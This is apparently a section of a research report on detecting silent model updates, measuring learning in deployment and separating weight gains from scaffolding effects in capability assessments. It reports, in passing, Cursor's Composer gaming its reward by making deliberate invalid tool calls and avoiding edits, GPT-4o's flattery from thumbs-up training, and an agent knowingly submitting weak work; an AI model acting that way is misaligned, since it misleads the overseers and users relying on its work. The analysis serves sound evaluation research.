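Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If its true success rate is 70%, the standard error of the score, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points. A second run has an error of its own, so the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A five-point fall could easily be chance.

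An assessor might want 80% power, which means detecting a real change four times out of five, with a false alarm in only 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. For a success rate *p* and a change of size *d*, each independent run then needs roughly

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

questions, where 7.84 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.05, that is about 1,300 questions per run.

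Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number, because questions that both get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise. If *D* is the share of questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly, the requirement becomes approximately

*n* = 7.84 × *D* / *d*².

Two unrelated sets of answers, each 70% accurate, would have one right and one wrong answer on 42% of questions, so detecting a five-point change would again take about 1,300 questions. Successive versions of one model usually agree more often. On a medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. At that value of *D*, about 380 questions are enough to detect a five-point change. About 100 questions, as in GardenBench, would reliably reveal only changes of around 10 points or more between single runs.

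Daily testing also produces more false alarms. Comparing 16 unchanged models with their previous day's scores, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce almost one alarm a day on average. Comparing pooled scores from several days before and several days after a suspected update is safer. Testing one version against itself also shows how much results vary without an update. When Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey, GPT-3.5's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would produce.

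### Comparing the text instead of the score

Marking answers only as right or wrong discards most of what a model writes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the text itself to test whether two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

The tester chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the served model. For a model with public weights, the reference is a copy that the tester runs. For a closed model, the reference has to be answers collected earlier from the same API, so the tester must have started before the suspected update.

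The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester then computes

distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

If the model hasn't changed, answers from different samples are about as similar as answers from the same sample, so the distance between the samples is close to zero. To see how much distance chance alone could produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance. If the real distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the served model differs from the reference.

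In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models that hid a watermark in their text. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of compression.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services ran something different from the weights Meta had published, and a few differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Only two of the nine companies behind the services had disclosed optimisations that could alter the output.

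Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, used the same test and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed statistically from OpenAI's. But it warns that a pass does not guarantee a faithful copy, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A test on short Wikipedia continuations would miss a change that appears only in long cyber tasks.

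For a capability assessment, the larger limitation is that the distance doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. On a coding benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39), and some large distances came with hardly any difference. An assessor can use the test to detect a change with little effort, but still has to rerun the capability tests to find out whether the model has become more capable.

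### Few documented gains

Most of these cases involve a decline or a change in behaviour. The gains are in ordinary skills, such as GPT-4's coding and GPT-3.5's arithmetic in 2023, and none is a documented rise in dangerous capability.

One small gain came from the serving software. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4 through its API, OpenAI fixed a bug in the component that processes images. It told developers that some uses might now "see improved quality" and that they did not need to take any action. OpenAI published the change but did not rename the model. Earlier tests that required GPT-5.4 to read images, such as diagrams of laboratory work, may have understated what the model could do after the fix.

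Updates can also change how readily a system gives harmful answers, which matters to an attacker even if the system's skills stay the same. In 2023 the changes were mostly toward safer behavior, and GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak prompt far better in June than in March. In June 2025 the opposite happened with OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI deployed a new snapshot to improve the length of replies and withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

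The lack of documented dangerous gains is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Providers usually have a commercial reason to advertise a large improvement and give it a new name, which makes a large unannounced gain less likely. But the outside tests described here cover prime numbers, birds and bookshelves, and would miss a gain in attacking networks or designing pathogens. Outsiders who tried to test for those skills directly would run into the provider's safeguards, and they could not tell from a refusal whether the model lacked the skill.

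## What deployed systems have learned from use

Outsiders can often detect that a deployed model has changed, but a provider that trains on its users' activity knows what went into the change and can measure the result. Cursor and Meta have published such measurements. Researchers have also run controlled experiments on agents that learn by storing notes, without changing their weights. The gains measured so far are much narrower than the predictions about learning in deployment, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's warning that it breaks safety evaluations.

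### From a keypress to a new checkpoint

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it handles over 400 million requests a day, so records of accepted and rejected suggestions build up quickly. The logging can be simple. In the open-source imitation described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass.

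The next step turns these records into a reward. In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. It has to learn to estimate that chance from the code. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

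Cursor then trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The model varies its suggestions somewhat at random, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely. The calculation works only on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release every intermediate checkpoint to users to collect data for the next update. At the time of the post, releasing a checkpoint and collecting that data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

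Composer, Cursor's coding agent, goes through the same steps on its five-hour cycle, with a check for regressions before each release.

### Cursor's results

Cursor released a Tab model trained this way in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Jackson and colleagues report that it made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming programmers typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the whole reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected. This made the product less distracting, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code.

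In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues published results for Composer from an A/B test, which compares outcomes for users given different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. Cursor does not give the test's length, number of participants or margin of error. Both sets of figures come from the vendor and measure how users responded to a product. Neither post includes a before-and-after score on a general test of capability.

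### Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, describing 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven internally before the public launch in July 2024, then deployed eight more by April 2025.

For each new version, Meta sampled recent user conversations and generated several candidate replies to each. A separate reward model scored the replies, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the best ones before a round of reinforcement learning. The reward model had learned mostly from the preferences of trained annotators, because Meta found users' own reactions too noisy. Meta tried five kinds of reaction and kept two, whether the user wrote again within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up, which it used only to help select training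 data.

Meta tested each deployed version for seven days, typically on 10% of traffic, against another 10% that kept the existing model. It measured "breadth" (how regularly people used the characters) and "depth" (how much they used them if they used them at all). Seven of the eight versions improved both, raising breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Some of these gains came from new features. Letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting the model decide when to send one contributed to a further 2.1% rise in the next version.

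Meta trained the same checkpoint twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest model and once on prompts from conversations with older versions. Training on the newer prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. But live use explains little of the paper's most striking improvement, a fall in violations of a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%, because the rate had already reached 7.5% in the last version before launch.

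### Rewarding what users accept

Users may accept a reply that is incorrect or unsafe. If Tab suggests a database query that works but also lets an attacker read other customers' records, and the programmer accepts it without noticing the flaw, the system logs a success. RLinf's editor waits ten seconds for the user's response, Meta counted replies within ten minutes, and Composer gets its feedback within an hour, so a flaw that surfaces months later doesn't affect the reward.

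A model can also learn to avoid penalties instead of improving its work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell until Cursor changed the reward.

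Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for failures that users can see, but live training gives no protection when users like a bad result, as with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company traced partly to thumbs-up ratings. Even in Composer's case, Cursor caught the fall in editing through its own monitoring.

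Meta trained its twelfth version too hard on an estimate of users' taste. On Meta's reward score for user traffic, this version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, whereas successful versions had won between 50% and 65%. On the score for internal traffic, it won only 43.7%. Breadth barely changed, depth fell by 2.9%, and the model's use of emojis jumped. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning of overfitting.

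### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data can also damage what a model could already do. *Continual Learning Exam* traces this problem, catastrophic forgetting, to research from 1989 and defines it as a substantial loss of earlier capabilities caused by later learning. It happens because a neural network does not store each skill separately, so the same weights may contribute to arithmetic, French and the refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Training on coding sessions adjusts those weights to raise the coding reward. If the training data contains no arithmetic and no dangerous requests, the reward does not fall when the model gets worse at handling either. What a model learned in safety training is therefore as vulnerable as any other skill that the new data leaves out.

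Common ways to keep a model from losing old skills during further training include mixing old examples into the new data, penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, and training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. Meta used the first, adding Llama's original post-training data to its own. Its seventh version still scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, against 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% against 86.0% on a set of short programming tasks. On easier school mathematics it lost less than three points. The same kind of training on chat caused these losses, but live use did not, because this version predates the public launch.

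Retraining on old data can preserve old skills when the task stays similar. Meta retrained its reward model on all the preference data collected so far, and by December 2024 the model agreed with annotators on 74.2% of comparisons from the September batch, slightly more than the September model's 72.5%. The September model, however, agreed with annotators on only 57.5% of the December comparisons, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

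Neither company reports that live training weakened its model's refusals of harmful requests, but the published measurements could not rule this out. The only regression test Cursor names is its own coding benchmark. Meta put safety examples into its training data and required each version to pass automated checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. It reports that refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5% on prompts from users. Meta's list of tracked response measures does not include how often the model wrongly answers harmful requests, although training against refusals could plausibly raise that number.

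### Experiments on memory with fixed weights

An agent that learns only by storing text does not risk overwriting its weights. This kind of memory is already in ordinary use. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, notes that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. The best evidence on how much this improves either product's work comes from experiments.

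Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of different tasks in each of four environments. They scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. One version of the agent kept its successful past attempts in its context, the text that the model reads before answering. Another trained a small add-on to the weights by reinforcement learning, and a third did both. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

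| Environment | No learning | Past attempts in context | Weight training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in one code repository (22 tasks) | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through a set of apps (21 tasks) | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| Taking measurements in a simulated laboratory (22 tasks) | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| Repairing queries to one database (44 tasks) | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
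| Mean | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

Stored attempts added 20.6 points on average, and weight training added 8.2. The agent with stored attempts did better than the agent whose weights had changed, although it had learned nothing by the narrow definition of learning that Xu and colleagues favour. A different method of weight training, in which the model learns to imitate what it would have done with hindsight, reduced success on the file tasks from 57.7% to 44.8%.

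The agent seems to have learned how each environment works. It searched the repository less, and it almost stopped looking up how the apps worked. The same habit made it careless with the database, where it increasingly submitted a repair without running a query first. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test whether experience in one environment helped in another.

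Other results suggest that gains depend heavily on how closely the new task resembles the old one. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. Two models handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could always search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule for future use. Mistral Large's average success rate was 6.4% without memory and 10.3% when it learned only from pass or fail verdicts. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate was 17.0%. The same corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

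These gains came from repeated attempts at the same requests. When the agent first attempted the later requests, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, yet its success on first attempts was statistically no better than without memory. Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory did more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and each model improved when it read the other's rules. The improvement from shared rules shows that another model can use them, but both models worked on the same 97 requests. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

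In Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, frontier models from early 2026 worked through sequences of related problems in six fields. The researchers ran each system with and without its history and calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it would have gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context had the largest gain, 25.4%. It learned clearly in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio channels, but hardly at all in software engineering, poker or the analysis of medical studies. Most purpose-built memory systems produced smaller gains than simply giving the same model its history, though one, Mem0, matched that approach. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often persisted in early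 mistakes despite feedback, for instance after a database had changed its format halfway through.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 120 sets of professional assignments. A second submission after feedback raised the share of completed assignments by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain mixes learning with the benefit of a hint and another try. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes, but does not report, a comparison with agents whose notes are wiped before each set, which would be needed to isolate what agents carried from one set to the next.

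There is some evidence of wider transfer. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), agents extracted general strategies from their successes and failures on web tasks. Success rates rose by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points with three models. On tasks that required using lessons across several websites, the method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 4.6 points. Moving between websites is still a modest step compared with moving from web shopping to laboratory planning, for example.

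### Gains that could alter a risk judgement

None of the results from Cursor or Meta would change an assessment's conclusions about weapons, cyberattacks or automated research. Withholding unwanted code suggestions does not make a model more useful to an attacker. Longer conversations with chat characters may raise concerns about dependence, but most pre-deployment assessments do not measure it.

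The memory experiments are more relevant, even though none were designed to measure dangerous skills. Someone attacking a company's network over several weeks faces many different tasks in one environment, much as the agent in the code repository did. That agent's success rate rose from 13.4% to 33.4% with no change to its weights. If notes on a target network helped an attacking agent as much, tests that start every attempt with an empty memory would understate what it could do. This is an extrapolation from a small model fixing ordinary bugs, and larger models may gain less because they need fewer hints.

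One model can also use memory built up by another. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the banking requests when it read Claude Sonnet 5's rules, compared with 17.0% when it used its own. The higher figure was more than four times its rate without memory. An assessment of a weaker model could therefore become outdated when somebody shares a stronger model's memory. Providers can keep this memory inside a hosted product, but they cannot control what memory people use with downloaded weights.

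The evidence on weight updates lacks scores on dangerous tasks from successive versions of one live-trained model. Cursor's posts contain no such scores, and Meta's benchmark comparison covers general skills in pre-launch versions. A provider that has saved its checkpoints could still produce these scores by running the same cyber and biology tests on versions several months apart.

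## How much of the improvement is learning and how much is scaffolding

Comparing saved checkpoints would show the effect of new weights, but people use the model through a scaffold, the software around it, and providers often replace both at once. If a coding assistant solves 40% of a set of tasks at launch and 75% a year later, those scores don't show how much of the 35-point gain came from training and how much from a better scaffold.

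### Testing old and new parts together

The remedy is to run all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same token budget. Suppose the scores, in per cent, are these:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 | 50 |
| New weights | 55 | 75 |

In the old scaffold, the new weights add 15 points (55 − 40), which leaves 20 for the scaffold (75 − 55). An analyst who changes the scaffold first finds that it adds 10 points (50 − 40), which leaves 25 for the weights (75 − 50). Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. Statisticians call the excess the interaction:

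75 − 55 − 50 + 40 = 10.

The interaction could arise if the new training taught the model to divide long jobs among copies of itself, which helps little until the scaffold can start the copies. Averaging over the two orders in which the weights and scaffold could be changed attributes 20 points to the weights and 15 to the scaffold, but splitting the interaction evenly is only a convention.

An assessor often needs a single score from the table more than the share of the improvement due to learning or scaffolding. If the launch weights are available for download, anyone can run them with the new scaffold, so the relevant score is 50. The score of 75 becomes relevant when the provider serves the new weights.

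The interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 questions per cell and independent runs, its standard error would be about 9.6 points, nearly as large as the interaction. An 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would require about 725 questions per cell, though fewer if all four systems answer the same questions.

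### METR's experiment on GPT-4

In 2024, METR ran part of this comparison on GPT-4 to estimate roughly how large safety margins should be. The models are long out of date, but few later studies have separated the effects of training and scaffolding as carefully.

METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering difficult science questions with web access. It did not use any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents' scores had levelled off.

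METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which could only execute shell commands and Python code. The three versions were the base model with only pre-training, the model OpenAI launched in March 2023, and the June 2023 update. METR then kept the June weights and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's chat and function-calling format, then added tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model to choose one.

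The base model succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2) and the June version on 30% (±6), so OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points. METR gained roughly as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements raised the June version's score to 38% (±6) in that scaffold, but this 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

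Only part of the 25-point gain came after release. It covers two steps, from the base model to the March version and from March to June, and OpenAI finished the first before customers could use GPT-4. The gain also reflects everything OpenAI did in post-training. METR did not separate the effect of any training on users' conversations from the rest, so the study is evidence about developer training, not about learning from use.

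METR never tested the base model in the best scaffold. It measured the effect of the weights only in a poor scaffold, and the effect of the scaffold only on good weights, so the interaction between them is unknown. The 8 points attributed to scaffolding also partly reflect training, because the best scaffold used a reward model that METR made by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4 on human ratings of actions.

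METR gives reasons its results could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks at a difficulty where these agents would probably differ, which may exaggerate every gap, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. But OpenAI may have optimised GPT-4 less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which would leave outsiders more room to improve it on dangerous tasks. METR also could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights.

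### Compute-equivalent gain

An 8-point gain on METR's tasks can't be compared directly with an 8-point gain on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues therefore translated improvements into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a score *p*, and a post-training technique raises this to *p*\*. Let *C*′ be the compute it would take to train a model that reaches *p*\* without the technique. Then

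compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for small models that used a technique and beat larger models that did not. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain from the technique. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

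Where they had no such pair, they sometimes assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On one mathematics test, 200 times more compute had raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the model that checks solutions had raised it by 8. The gain from the better checker was therefore about

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 and some were above 20. These are some examples:

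| Technique | Does it change the model's weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent that searches a tree of possible actions | No | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
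| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | No, but the checker needs training | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Toolformer | Yes | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Yes | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Yes | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

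The survey mixes fine-tuning with scaffolding, so its summary figures can't be used to estimate the effect of either. The boundary between them has also moved. Step-by-step reasoning was a prompting technique in 2022, but OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The weights at launch now include a gain that outsiders once got from a prompt, so the prompt adds less.

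The measure can also exaggerate a technique's benefit. If 200 times more compute had raised the mathematics score by only 2 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as 200^(8/2), or 1.6 billion, times more compute. The technique would be no better, and the figure would be huge only because extra compute hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and regard some of their estimates as implausible. They calculate a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques.

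The survey gives further reasons to distrust individual figures. Some of the larger models in its comparisons had received too little training for their size, which made the techniques look better, and the gains from step-by-step prompting were smaller when calculated with data from newer models. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. The ratio may be meaningless for agents, because a model without tools cannot browse the web however much compute went into training it. Gains probably don't multiply, so two techniques that each have a gain of 5 on the same task are likely to give less than 25 together. The survey is decent evidence that cheap techniques can match a several-fold increase in training compute, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular released model will improve.

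### Large and small effects in recent models

In February 2026, two years after its GPT-4 study, METR again found little benefit from changing the scaffold. It compared commercial coding agents with the two plain scaffolds it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate them. Triframe runs only the top-rated action.

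METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, ReAct and Claude Code, and of OpenAI's GPT-5 in two others, Triframe and Codex. Claude Code and Codex are the companies' own coding agents. METR then recalculated the estimates on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR concludes that the choice of scaffold makes no huge difference for these models, which doesn't rule out a moderate one.

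Other researchers had found a very large difference with the same model. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce results from a scientific paper, using the paper's code and data. The team that runs it normally uses its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, but the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. They checked, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives scores for four Anthropic models, in per cent:

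| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 42 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

These are separately named models, not silent updates of one model, but they allow a four-way comparison of weights and scaffolding. For the two Sonnet models, the effects are nearly additive. The newer weights add 11 or 15 points, depending on the scaffold, and Claude Code adds 14 or 18, depending on the model, so the interaction is only 4 points.

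Opus 4.1 scores 51% in CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 scores 78% in Claude Code. Changing only the model or only the scaffold lowers the 51% score by about 9 points, to about 42%. Making the second change then adds about 36 points. The interaction between model and scaffold is therefore about 45 points, which is larger than the whole 27-point improvement, so any division of that improvement between weights and scaffold would mean little.

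The score then rose again, from 78% to 95%, with the same weights and scaffold. The team had found marking problems in nine tasks, so it accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight and removed the ninth, which depended on data that was no longer online.

The effect was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it uses fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

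*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize scores for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, of 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. The new weights therefore added 7.6 points in the standard harness and 0.1 with the adapter. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with the adapter, which left almost no room for improvement, so the small gain doesn't show that the adapter made the new training useless.

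Software explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to it. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the older GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed history, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set of games, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of about 60 points between two models with similar software must be due in large part to the weights.

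*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) was designed to measure the effect of scaffolding under controlled conditions. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions for a general assistant, aiming for three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct, and the second was a team of a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, a planner wrote a complete plan and handed it to a fresh executor.

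On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the team, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. When he counted those attempts as failures, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points for Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The strongest Claude model in the test depended most on its scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on theirs.

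Some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than the scaffold's structure. ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, including a text editor and a search tool instead of the browser. In Starace's statistical model, those two scaffolds gave Opus nearly the same advantage over ReAct. Structure can still matter when the tools are identical. On the easier questions, Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, scored only 22.6% with the planner and executor, clearly below its score with the team.

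### Why the results differ

METR and the CORE-Bench team both compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in their own scaffolds. METR found no advantage for Claude Code, while the CORE-Bench team found one of 36 points. The results probably differ because the teams' own scaffolds differed. METR has two general scaffolds, and it compared each commercial product with the one that preliminary results suggested was better for the model, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The CORE-Bench team used CORE-Agent, which contained detailed low-level instructions that had helped weaker models but that the team suspects hold back stronger ones. In 2024, METR similarly found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own basic one with the same model. A large gain from a new scaffold may therefore mean that the old one was poor.

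Developers can also tune a model to their own scaffold. The CORE-Bench team suggests that Anthropic did this with the 4.5 models and Claude Code, which would fit the reversal between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so a harness that discards the reasoning runs them under conditions unlike their training. However, Opus 4.5 did as well in ReAct as in Claude Code on METR's tasks, which limits how much tuning can explain. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, but thinks it could plausibly do much better in Codex. It doubts that the model's time horizon would more than double.

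The type of task also matters. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent learns the rules move by move, so losing its earlier reasoning is especially damaging. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every action, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost access to its oldest moves. METR's tasks require an agent to work without help from start to finish, whereas people usually check on Claude Code and Codex during a task. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user. Claude Code's to-do lists may also have hurt performance. In one run, Opus 4.5 realised only at the last step of its plan that its solution was weak, and submitted it anyway.

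Token budgets explain less here than they did in AISI's cyber tests. METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. On ARC-AGI-3, the better harness, the adapter, used 49% fewer tokens across the games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses. In Starace's test, the two structured scaffolds made less than half as many tool calls as ReAct on the harder questions.

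A good scaffold can partly replace inference compute. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. An assessor who tested only the standard harness would overestimate how much the model's performance depends on its reasoning budget, because customers can use it with an adapter.

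Faulty scoring can hide a gain or create a false one. METR found that its scoring software had rejected correct answers from the commercial scaffolds because of stray spaces or line breaks, and it re-scored those runs. The CORE-Bench team did not notice scoring faults while the best agents scored around 20%, and found them only when a strong agent solved tasks in unexpected ways. The choice of tasks also affects scores. If most tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement can turn many failures into successes at once, making the score jump.

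### Whether released models have much unused ability

The size of these effects bears on a dispute about how much more people could get out of a model after its release. Some of the most striking evidence that the answer is a lot comes from Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent harness. It reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness and 30.16% without it. Outsiders got this gain without changing the weights, and Strands Agents concludes that much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness. Starace cites an older example from Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with thorough elicitation. METR's own gains in 2024 were small, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

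The case that scaffolding adds little rests mainly on two METR studies. In 2024, METR put considerable effort into its scaffold and gained 8 points, which might have been due to chance. It tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. Two years later, METR found that products Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more effort into did no better than its scaffolds.

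Some of the largest gains also come from removing a restriction in the test. The official ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-5.6 Sol left out retained reasoning and condensed history, which OpenAI was already using in ChatGPT and Codex when it applied them to the benchmark. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores rely on one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that models are compared fairly. That is a good reason when the goal is to rank models, but it makes the scores poorly suited to a safety assessment, because an attacker will use whatever settings work best.

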